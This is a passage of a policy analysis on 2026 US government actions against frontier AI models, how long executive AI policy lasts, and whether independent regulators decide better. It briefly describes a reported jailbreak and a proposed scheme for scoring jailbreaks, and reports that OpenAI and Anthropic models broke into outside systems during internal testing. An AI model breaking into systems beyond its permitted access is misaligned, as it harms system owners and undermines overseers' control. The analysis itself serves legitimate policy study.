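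But withdrawing every model with a 2 percent chance of danger would mean withdrawing nearly all of them, because every current model has jailbreaks and someone can always report one. Anthropic made this objection on the night of the order. A false alarm may also do more harm than the example assumes. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models.

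The case for stopping first therefore depends on someone quickly measuring how bad a particular jailbreak is. Neither the government nor the industry had an agreed way to do that in June. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

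Caution also doesn't explain why the letter gave Anthropic no details of the threat. A company can't quickly fix a security flaw that officials won't describe. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence by the night of June 12.

### A reliability test

The table applies five checks of reliability to the two cases and lists what outsiders still don't know.

| Check | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
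|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; an unnamed official spoke of a bar at Mythos level | None; a source called the model "Mythos-like" |
| Technical evidence disclosed | None from the government; Anthropic published its own tests | None from the government; the testing center's results are private |
| Treatment | Forced withdrawal three days after launch; public version offline for 19 days | Request before launch; about 20 approved partners for 13 days, then general release |
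| Reasons given | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, in a private letter that reporters obtained | Security concerns, mostly through unnamed sources |
| Route of appeal | License application to Commerce, or a lawsuit on limited grounds | None, because there was no order to appeal |
| Unknown | What other companies reported; what evaluation Commerce relied on; whether anyone in China used the jailbreak | How officials vetted partners; what the tests found; what would have happened if OpenAI had refused |

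The best evidence of reliability is in the first row. On June 13, Axios reported an official's statement that any model at or above Mythos level would have to go through the administration. Less than two weeks later, officials applied roughly that rule to Anthropic's main competitor, which had better relations with the White House, rather than letting it launch freely.

The government treated Anthropic much more harshly than OpenAI, but there are innocent explanations. Fable 5 was already public, so officials could not quietly delay it. GPT-5.6 came second, when both sides knew the possible consequences of a refusal. A reliable agency would still have had to show that the difference was due to the evidence and not to how the companies behaved toward officials. People outside the government cannot check whether it was.

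Companies have poor options for appeal in both cases. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court, although a company can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution. OpenAI's position was arguably worse in one respect, because it received a request instead of an order, which left little for a court to strike down. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if Congress creates a fair and transparent process. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would replace the present arrangement.

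### The request about cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

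This request concerned research, an earlier stage than the June decisions dealt with, and it came from the NSA, the agency best qualified to judge the subject. The main worry is the agency's conflicting interests, not its skill. The NSA protects government communications, but it also breaks other people's codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. A pause could give banks and hospitals time to change their encryption, or it could give the agency time to read more messages. Outsiders couldn't tell which was happening.

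The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a strong argument against a long pause, but less so against a short one. It is unclear whether the companies refused the request, accepted part of it or are still negotiating.

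### What a handful of secret cases can establish

The government can take an American AI model off the market in an evening, with no published standard and no formal review by other departments. It can also get a company to delay a launch by asking. One case of each is enough to show that these powers exist in practice, whatever anyone's motives were.

Motives are much harder to establish from so few cases. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that officials were retaliating against Anthropic and that they were being even-handed. Harsher treatment of Anthropic was very likely if they were retaliating, say 90 percent, and still fairly likely if they were even-handed, say 60 percent, because Fable 5 was already public and the company disputed the problem. The harsher treatment should then raise that person's estimate of retaliation only from 50 to 60 percent. Someone who starts at 70 percent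 because of the Pentagon dispute should end at about 78. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, the June events alone should change people's estimates less than one would expect from the public argument.

The known decisions are also a skewed sample, because people learn about a decision when a product disappears or a memo leaks. Google said in July that it had given the government one of its cyber models before release. If officials asked for changes or a delay and Google agreed, nobody outside the company and the government would know. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that they have, but such evidence would be in a secret list of trusted partners.

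The cases provide almost no evidence on whether the decisions made anyone safer. No public evidence shows that the 19 days stopped an attack, and the security experts who wanted Fable 5 back can't easily count the software flaws that defenders failed to fix without it.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during internal testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. No export-control order against either company over these break-ins has become public. The government appears to have treated the two companies alike, but its apparent inaction is odd given that a possible misuse drew its strongest response in June. The comparison is limited, because export controls may be the wrong tool for an accident during a company's own tests.

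A more informative case would be one where an outsider reports a jailbreak like Amazon's in a Mythos-level model already on sale from a company on good terms with the White House. If officials gave that company 90 minutes too, the suspicion of retaliation would be much weaker. If they gave it two weeks and a list of technical questions, it would be much harder to believe that the June decision was only about security.

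## How long executive AI policy lasts and what can be undone

The government's June 2026 decisions about AI models rested on an executive order, a letter to one company and a request to another. The current president or a later one could drop all three within days. How much that matters depends on how often leaders reverse policies they inherit, what a reversal requires, and which effects remain afterwards.

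### How long orders and agencies last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied the revocation of executive orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the year-by-year risk that an order still in force will end. She argued that how long an order lasts depends on the conditions under which a president signed it and on later politics. She found that orders last longer when presidents wrote them while in conflict with Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes this to the higher quality and wider agreement that such conflict forces on an order.

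*Executive Action that Lasts*, by Lowande and Poznansky, repeated the analysis and found that not all of these results hold up well. It corrected errors in the data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. About 23 percent of the revocations in the original data came from a single order that Reagan signed in 1986, which canceled more than 360 orders that the White House itself called obsolete or inactive. Most of the effects changed in size or sign with the choice of control variables. The most robust predictor of revocation was disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one who inherited it.

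About three-quarters of the executive orders in a dataset running to January 2021 had not been revoked. An order had about an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance was 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Most of these orders were obscure, though, and a contested order on a prominent subject is probably more likely to be revoked. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single order.

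Agencies also end more often than people tend to think. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted 426 federal agencies created after 1945, of which 251 (59 percent) had ended by 1997. Other agencies usually took over the work. A president from the other party raised the yearly risk of termination by about 67 percent, and the risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House.

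In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) studied which designs last, using 416 of these agencies. Agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive fifty years than agencies created by executive action. Agencies that bypassed the normal White House budget review had about a 60 percent chance of surviving that long, compared with 20 percent for the rest. Fixed terms for an agency's leaders made the least difference, 35 percent versus 25 percent, and the evidence for that gap was the weakest.

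Congress may give the strongest designs to agencies it already values, in which case the effects of an agency's popularity would be mistaken for effects of its design. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did and for whether the parties shared power when the agency began, which reduces this worry but can't remove it.

The federal testing center belongs to the fragile group because the Commerce Department created it on Biden's instructions. Since January 2025, the president has come from the other party, and his party has controlled Congress. By the 2002 estimates, those two conditions together roughly triple the yearly risk that an agency is ended. The center survived, but Lewis counted an agency as ended only if it disappeared or lost its name, location and functions together. His measure would therefore miss the order to stop publishing reports, and an agency unable to say anything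 unwelcome could count as surviving for decades.

### What each kind of reversal takes

The table ranks policy instruments from easiest to hardest to reverse. The times are rough estimates, not measured averages.

| Instrument | What a new leader has to do | Rough time | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Tell the company that the request no longer stands | Hours | The limited launch of GPT-5.6 |
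| Executive order | Sign another order | A day, plus drafting | Biden's 2023 AI order |
| Agency guidance | Get the agency to withdraw or rewrite it | Days to withdraw, months to replace | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| Rule made with public comment | Propose the change, take comments, answer them and give reasons that a court will accept | One to three years | Commerce's 2024 proposal on reporting by developers, still unfinished when Biden left office |
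| Statute | Pass a bill through both houses, normally with 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature | Years, often never | The 2018 law behind export controls |

The order of the middle rows is debatable, because an agency can delete guidance as quickly as a president can revoke an order. Guidance ranks higher here because companies build it into their procedures and may keep using it after the agency withdraws it. Thrower points out in *Trump's executive orders can make change* that executive orders also take longer to issue than they appear to, since drafting one requires bargaining with the agencies involved.

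A rule that an agency finishes in a president's last months is also much easier to remove than one from the first year, because the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a new rule by a fast-track procedure within a limited period.

An informal request is the easiest policy to end, but outsiders may not learn that it has ended. Officials could also end or rewrite the White House's unpublished testing framework at any time, and only the companies they told would know.

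### The 2023 order and the turn of 2026

Biden signed his main AI order on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, so it lasted less than 15 months. The reporting duty ended with the order because Commerce had not finished the rule that would have made the duty permanent.

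The testing center outlasted the order. It already had staff, money and a place inside Commerce, and ending it would have taken a separate decision. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of presidential policy, suggests another possible reason. A president acting alone can help a weak group early on, which may soften opposition before a hostile successor takes office. OpenAI's public requests for more money for the center are consistent with this explanation, although one company's lobbying is weak evidence.

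By May 2026 the White House was considering a review of models before release. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) complained that the administration had called Biden's reporting duty radical but was now building something similar, and arguably more intrusive, "from scratch". According to Lawfare, officials invited technology executives to an Oval Office signing ceremony for the change, then canceled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and others. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version with a shorter access period.

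Research on how long executive policy lasts mostly explains reversals by a change of president, but this time a president reversed his own policy. The most likely cause is Anthropic's Mythos model, which gave officials a specific danger to worry about in April, so the reversal looks like learning. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that there was more continuity, because the new order relied on broad executive discretion outside ordinary rulemaking, as the administration's earlier policies had. Both accounts can be right, since officials changed their minds about the danger but kept their way of governing. They can use the same discretion to undo whatever they set up this way.

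It is hard to say how much the 2025 revocation weakened oversight. The government lost the power to require access to developers' models, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept giving the center access voluntarily, so the government could still monitor the leading developers.

### Chip rules written and withdrawn

Export controls on AI chips have changed direction more often than any other part of AI policy. In April 2025, for example, the administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, but in July the administration said it would grant the licenses.

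The longest reversal was of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued a week before Biden left office. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

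A year later the rule was still law. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it, and that the press release was also a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce replied that the press release only described how it would use its discretion. The government has five years to bring a case over export violations, as the law firm Pillsbury warned its clients, so a later administration could in principle pursue companies over sales they made in reliance on the press release.

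Commerce sent a replacement rule to other agencies for review in late February 2026, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, and withdrew it on March 13. The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). That requirement made it look much like the rule it was meant to replace.

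Commerce removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, 18 months after the press release. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also restricts chips for data centers that sell large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, and requires licenses for sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

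Commerce could therefore have removed the old rule in a day at any time. Officials probably delayed because they opposed the rule but hadn't agreed on what they wanted instead. The episode also weakens the ranking in the table, since a formal rule stopped working overnight without anyone repealing it. The underlying statute, which Trump signed in 2018, stayed the same throughout, so a durable law doesn't make the policy under it durable if it gives officials wide discretion.

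According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce was unlikely to have used the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights against Anthropic in June, because it had rescinded the rule. But on GAO's account, the delay meant that the control was still legally in force when Lutnick sent his letter. It would have been an awkward basis for action, since Commerce had told everyone to ignore it and Anthropic's foreign users never received the weights. Commerce deleted the control in November, five months after it used export controls to take two models offline.

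### Effects that outlast the policy

In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return some kinds of military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles. The Defense Department had no use for much of it and had many of the items destroyed. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the vehicles were gone. Lowande and Poznansky found that the revocation had no practical effect on what the police received. They also found that presidents had revoked 21 percent of the orders that release, move or assign government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of other orders. Presidents have less reason to revoke orders of the first kind because doing so achieves less.

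The clearest example in AI of an action that can't be undone is publishing a model's weights, which no government can recall. Chip sales are similar. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have bought advanced Nvidia chips without licenses during an 18-month gap in enforcement, though Trump officials disputed that any gap existed. If the sales happened, a later license requirement would not bring the chips back.

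Access agreements are easier to replace on paper. A new government can sign another one in weeks, but it can't go back and test the models that developers released in the meantime. It must also persuade companies to sign after they saw Anthropic lose Fable 5 despite telling officials about it in advance.

A later administration can publish findings that an earlier one withheld, but it usually cannot recover findings that nobody recorded. For example, a study of how much a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task needs a comparison group working without such help. Once similar models are widely used, it becomes hard to find people who haven't already learned from one. Developers also retire old models, and some never release the versions testers most need, which are those without safeguards.

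Losing a team of experts falls somewhere in between, because a government can hire again. How long that takes depends heavily on how many people stayed. Suppose a team of 40 shrinks to 10 and a new leader decides to rebuild it. All of the following assumptions are illustrative:

- Approving the jobs takes three months, and recruiting and security checks take another six, so the first newcomers arrive in month 9. Later recruiting overlaps with training.
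- Training takes six months, and three experienced testers can train two newcomers at a time.
- Nobody else leaves.

The 10 remaining testers can train 6 newcomers by month 15, bringing the team to 16. Those 16 can train 10 more by month 21, and the last 14 finish training in month 27, for a total of 40. If only 3 testers had stayed, the team would grow from 3 to 5, 8, 13, 21, 35 and then 40, and rebuilding would take 45 months, almost a full presidential term.

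The seven extra people who stayed in the first case therefore save a year and a half. An agency could go faster by hiring experienced testers from AI companies, and would go slower if newcomers kept leaving. Cutting the training time to three months would reduce the two totals to 18 and 27 months. This suggests that a leader who wants a smaller team should be careful about cutting the last few experienced people, because they are worth far more to a successor than their share of the payroll.

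### When easy reversal helps

Being able to reverse a policy quickly is valuable in a field where people learn fast. Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was close to the best American ones and, by outside estimates, had needed far less computing than that threshold. If Congress had written the threshold into a statute, changing it would have taken another statute.

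Elected leaders can also fairly complain about inheriting arrangements they can't change. As a senator in 1938, Harry Truman argued for giving the regulation of waterways to an independent commission so that transport would not become a "political football". As president, he found American transport policy fragmented and incoherent and wanted a single department that would answer to him. Lewis uses the story to show that decisions to insulate agencies can each look sensible but together make the government unmanageable.

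To see when flexibility is the better choice, suppose a mistaken policy does 1 unit of harm a month, and officials can fix a flexible policy in 3 months but need 36 to fix a locked one. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that the next leader will wrongly scrap a good flexible policy, doing 24 units of harm.

| Chance that the policy is mistaken | Expected harm if flexible | Expected harm if locked |
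|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 3.6 |

With these invented numbers, a government should keep a policy flexible when it has a fair chance of being wrong and lock it in when it is probably right. The score at which a model counts as dangerous seems like something to keep flexible, because nobody has much experience of what a given score means. A requirement that testers record their findings should be locked in.

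This argument for flexibility depends on leaders reversing policies mainly because the policies were mistaken, but British evidence counts against that. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied UK executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found no link between an agency's performance against its targets and its risk of termination. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, and the replacements performed no better. If American leaders treat AI policy the same way, many reversals will not correct mistakes.

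Stability matters more when people have to invest before they see a return. Officials and companies, for example, must decide whether to trust a promise that the next leader can break. Stability also matters more when effects are permanent, or when measurements need to be compared with earlier ones. A testing center that changed its methods with every president could not tell whether models were becoming more dangerous. Even companies that welcomed light regulation dislike surprises. By late June 2026, some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relayed a Politico report.

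### Oversight systems in a successor's hands

A policy that lasts can also be misused by whoever inherits it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models governments that use AI to make administrative decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit. To make the AI's output legally defensible, officials build a review system with fixed criteria, records and a verdict of pass or flag. A successor inherits the system and, with some probability, wants to abuse it.

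Clear criteria make open violations easier to catch, but they also show dishonest insiders what counts as a violation. Peterson's main result is that once open violations have become too risky, making a system both easier to audit and more standardized can increase the danger, because insiders learn how to get a bad decision approved while following the formal rules. He also finds that later governments may struggle to undo a system that an earlier one adopted under pressure to modernize.

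The main weakness of the review is that officials can resubmit a decision until it passes. If an improper decision has a 20 percent chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one of ten slightly different versions passes is 89 percent, and the records will show that the approved version met every criterion.

Peterson's model is theoretical and concerns AI that governments use themselves, and he does not argue against standard procedures. But the problem would carry over to testing frontier models. If the government published the score at which a model counts as dangerous, outsiders could check its decisions, but an official who wanted to help a friendly company would also know which score to stay below and could ask for new test runs until one came out low enough. A record of every run, open to someone outside the chain of command, would expose this, but hiding the threshold would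 not. For now, American testing of frontier models has too few written rules for insiders to exploit.

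## Whether insulated bodies make better technical decisions

No independent agency has overseen frontier AI yet, so the evidence on whether insulation improves technical decisions comes from regulators of competition, money and transport.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Researchers distinguish formal independence, meaning what the law says, from actual independence, meaning whether politicians stay out of daily decisions. They measure formal independence by scoring statutes on features such as how long the agency's head serves, on what grounds the government may dismiss them, who funds the agency and whether a minister can overturn its decisions.

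Actual independence is harder to measure because informal pressure from ministers usually leaves no public record. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) used two indirect measures from research on central banks. Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government that were followed by a new agency head within six months. The turnover rate is one divided by the average number of years a head serves. An agency that has had five heads in 20 years has a turnover rate of 0.25. If the government changed four times in that period and a new head followed within six months on three of those occasions, the agency's political vulnerability is 75 percent.

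Both measures are crude. An agency head may leave for a better job, and another may last ten years by never displeasing a minister, which would make a docile agency look independent.

Hanretty and Koop studied regulators in seven sectors across 17 Western European countries. Agencies with more formal independence had more independence in practice, as did agencies in countries where the rule of law was stronger or where more political actors had to agree before the government could act. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The two findings are compatible because a law can make interference less likely without preventing it.

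### Competition authorities

*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018) is the most direct test of whether independence improves technical work. It uses data from 2005 to 2014 on competition authorities, which investigate cartels and examine mergers, in 30 mostly rich countries.

The measure of quality comes from Global Competition Review, a trade publication that rates each competition authority from one to five stars every year. It surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and its staff add interviews and data on budgets and caseloads. The ratings concern how well an authority investigates and analyzes cases. They don't depend on whether markets became more competitive, which has many other causes.

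Koop and Hanretty used 18 features of each authority's legal design to score its formal independence. They scored accountability to politicians separately, using 11 features such as a duty to send parliament an annual report. They controlled for staff numbers, legal powers, experience, specialization, EU membership and the general quality of the country's government.

| Change to an otherwise average authority | Chance of four stars or more |
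|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Independence rises to the top fifth | Just over 40% |
| Accountability rises to the top fifth | About 12% |

Broader legal powers helped about as much as independence, and 100 extra staff helped less. The negative effect of accountability was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis but not others.

Independence does little for an authority that is weak for other reasons. In this kind of model, a change that raises a 20 percent chance to 40 percent would raise a 5 percent chance only to about 15 percent. Some countries fit the pattern poorly. Germany's Federal Cartel Office scored low on formal independence but reached five stars, while Mexico's new commission had the highest independence score in the data and only three stars. Custom may protect the German office in ways that aren't in its statute.

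Only about one in seven of the invited experts answered the survey behind these ratings, and many respondents were lawyers who argue cases before the authorities they rated. Their ratings may reflect how predictable an authority is as well as whether it is right. Predictability is still valuable, since it is close to what reliability means for an AI tester.

A bigger limitation for AI oversight is that Koop and Hanretty compared only independent agencies, some better protected than others. They left out authorities inside a ministry, such as the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, so they would also have left out the federal testing center. Their result supports giving an independent agency more protection, but it doesn't show what an office inside a ministry would gain by leaving it.

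The accountability result also covers only a narrow set of checks. The study mostly counted annual plans, budgets and reports, which take up staff time and which politicians can use to signal displeasure. It did not measure checks by outside experts who rerun a test.

### Central banks and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks had higher and more variable inflation. In the 1970s, for example, inflation averaged about 5 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks scored highest for independence, and more than 12 percent in Britain and Italy. Countries with independent central banks had similar growth and unemployment to the rest, so independence did not seem to harm either.

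The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review for Congress, sets out the objections to the evidence linking central bank independence to low inflation. Alesina and Summers plotted countries on charts without controlling for other factors. When the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer added controls in 1997, the link disappeared. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, using other controls and a shorter period, still found a large effect in 18 rich countries. Countries whose voters hate inflation may also choose both independent central banks and low inflation, in which case the bank's legal status partly reflects that preference rather than causing low inflation. In the 1980s Japan had the lowest inflation of the 18 countries in the review, though one widely used index ranked its central bank as the second least independent.

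In the review, limits on a central bank's lending to the government predicted low inflation well, but rules protecting its leaders from politicians predicted very little. For AI oversight, limiting what politicians may ask of an agency may therefore do more than limiting whom they may dismiss, at least in countries where dismissals are rare anyway.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, central bank independence seems to do much more to explain the fall in inflation since the 1980s in emerging and developing economies than in rich ones. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argue that reforms granting this independence do most in countries with moderate checks on politicians, because leaders without checks ignore the law and leaders with strong checks already follow sound policies.

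### Presidents and the Federal Reserve

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) examines what happens in the United States when a politician pressures a central bank whose legal status stays the same, which comparisons between countries can't show. Drechsel went through the daily schedules of presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with officials of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

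A president may meet with the Fed's chair simply to get advice in a recession, so Drechsel anchored his estimates to a known case of pressure. In late 1971, Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and pressed his friend Arthur Burns, then the chair, to deliver them. The two met or spoke 17 times in each of the last two quarters of that year. Drechsel used a statistical model of the economy to separate the effects of this kind of contact from the usual effects of other events.

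He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the next decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. He found little sign that the pressure produced the higher output or lower unemployment that presidents wanted.

Drechsel defines a pressure shock as one that lowers interest rates and raises prices, so the initial direction of the price change is assumed, while its size and persistence are findings. Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could also have raised prices. To check this, Drechsel estimated a general inflation shock for that year without the data on meetings, and its effect on prices faded quickly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s produced results similar to the main ones.

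The Fed was formally independent throughout, so this is good evidence that legal protection doesn't stop a determined president whose friend runs the agency. Drechsel also found that political pressure raised people's inflation expectations more than ordinary rate cuts did, probably because the public could see the pressure. Similarly, if companies and foreign governments see politicians pressuring AI testers, they may discount even honest results.

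Trump has also tried to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook, but as of March 2026 the courts had allowed her to stay. The Supreme Court's June ruling on agency heads made an exception for the Fed, according to *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies* (Viviani, 2026).

### Why AI risk is harder to learn from

Economists could reach these conclusions because governments publish inflation figures every month and most people agree that 12 percent is too high. They also had decades of data from many countries, and archivists had kept the presidents' schedules.

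No statistic measures AI risk the way the inflation rate measures rising prices. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a system built for one task has a settled standard of correctness, while a general-purpose model gives open-ended answers that may be wrong in ways no single score captures. They also report that Britain's AI testing institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not give confident assurance that a system was safe. Two governments could therefore test the same model competently and disagree about the danger, and no later statistic would show which was right.

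Insulated experts make serious mistakes, but they can notice them when they get good feedback. In 2021 Fed officials expected a rise in inflation to pass quickly, and they reached that view without pressure from a president. Inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, and the Fed raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5 percent in little over a year. An AI agency that underestimated a risk as badly might not find out until someone got hurt.

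Feedback on inflation was slow too. Nixon won reelection well before prices had fully responded to the easy money of 1971, so voters had little chance to punish him for the resulting inflation.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

Unlike central banks and competition authorities, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes findings but not decisions. It investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, along with major accidents on railroads, roads, pipelines and water. It can subpoena evidence, but unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it doesn't issue licenses, and it can't write rules or ground aircraft. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and sends recommendations to whoever could act on them, which for aviation is usually the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department. Congress moved the Board out of that department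 in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department freely.

About 82 percent of the Board's recommendations have led to safety improvements that it found acceptable, according to a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2025). That is impressive for a body that can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. But the Board itself judges what is acceptable, and the percentage counts a new warning label the same as an expensive device. Some of the costly recommendations go unadopted for years. The Board had urged the FAA since 2008 to require equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, but the FAA still hadn't done so when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

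That crash also tested the Board's independence. Trump blamed diversity hiring the next day, without evidence. A year later the Board mainly blamed the FAA, which had allowed a helicopter route to run close to a runway approach. The president had already started removing Board members when its investigators reached this unwelcome conclusion.

The Board has five members, no more than three from one party. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, as Warner's letter noted. In May 2025, when the Board had nearly 1,250 active cases, Trump removed its Democratic vice chair, Alvin Brown, without giving a reason (Carrier Management, 2025). The Senate confirmed his replacement, an American Airlines executive, 50 to 45 along party lines (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026). In November 2026 a judge upheld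 Brown's removal and rejected his claim of racial discrimination (Moore, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, 2026).

In March 2026 Trump also fired Todd Inman, a Republican who had led the Board's early work at the scene of the Washington crash. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the Board's meetings. Inman denied all of it, according to *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026). If the reports were true, any president should have removed him, and the old law would have allowed it. But for-cause protection would also have required the White House to defend its reasons if he went to court, which would have given the public more to go on than an accusation and a denial.

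The vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced his retirement in August (NTSB 2026). That would leave three members unless a new one joined by October 2, according to *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan 2026). Three is the legal minimum for Board decisions, so vacancies alone could stop the Board from adopting reports.

No evidence has emerged that the dismissals changed a finding, though it is early, since investigations take a year or more. Career investigators do most of the work and put their evidence in a public file. The members vote on major cases in open meetings, where anyone who wanted to soften a conclusion would have to argue for it publicly.

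The Board investigates accidents that have already happened and can see whether similar ones recur, which gives it more evidence than an AI tester has before a model's release. The nearest AI equivalent to the Board's work is investigating incidents, such as the break-ins by AI models in 2026.

### The British institute and the EU AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which supervises developers under the EU's AI Act, do work similar to the federal testing center's.

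| | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Part of the science and technology ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About 125 in 2025, only some of them working on frontier models |
| Budget | Roughly £60 million a year | About €46 million at the start |
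| Access to models | Voluntary | Can demand documents and access, and the Commission can fine developers |
| Publications | Test results, research and free testing software | Mainly guidelines and a code of practice for developers |
| Political pressure | Ministers narrowed its work in 2025 | Lobbying by companies and the US government |

The British institute had to earn its access. In spring 2024 Politico reported that most leading companies had still not let it test models before release. That May it published results for five models without naming them. By April 2026 it could test Anthropic's Mythos and publish its findings within days.

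The institute is probably the best evidence that a technical body can do good work inside a ministry. It had money, it could pay well by civil service standards, and both Conservative and Labour governments wanted it to succeed. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, kept his post when Labour took power in 2024, while the first director of the American center announced her departure within three weeks of Trump's return. On Hanretty and Koop's measure of political vulnerability, Britain therefore scores 0 percent and the United States 100 percent. One change of government in each country is too few to prove much, but the contrast fits what else is known about the two bodies.

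British ministers have still used their control. In February 2025 they renamed the institute and ended its work on bias, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Ministers were directing the institute's work rather than interfering with its results. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. A harsh finding about Anthropic would now embarrass the ministry that employs the testers. In late 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but the government hasn't passed a law to do it.

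The EU chose the opposite mix, with strong legal powers and little published testing. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), and the Commission's power to fine began a year later.

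The AI Office isn't insulated either. It belongs to the Commission, which is led by politicians who also negotiate trade with Washington. It also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so it has conflicting duties, like the American center. In 2025 the US government objected to the code of practice, and dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused at first, but in 2026 the EU delayed several duties for high-risk uses of AI, while mostly keeping those on frontier models.

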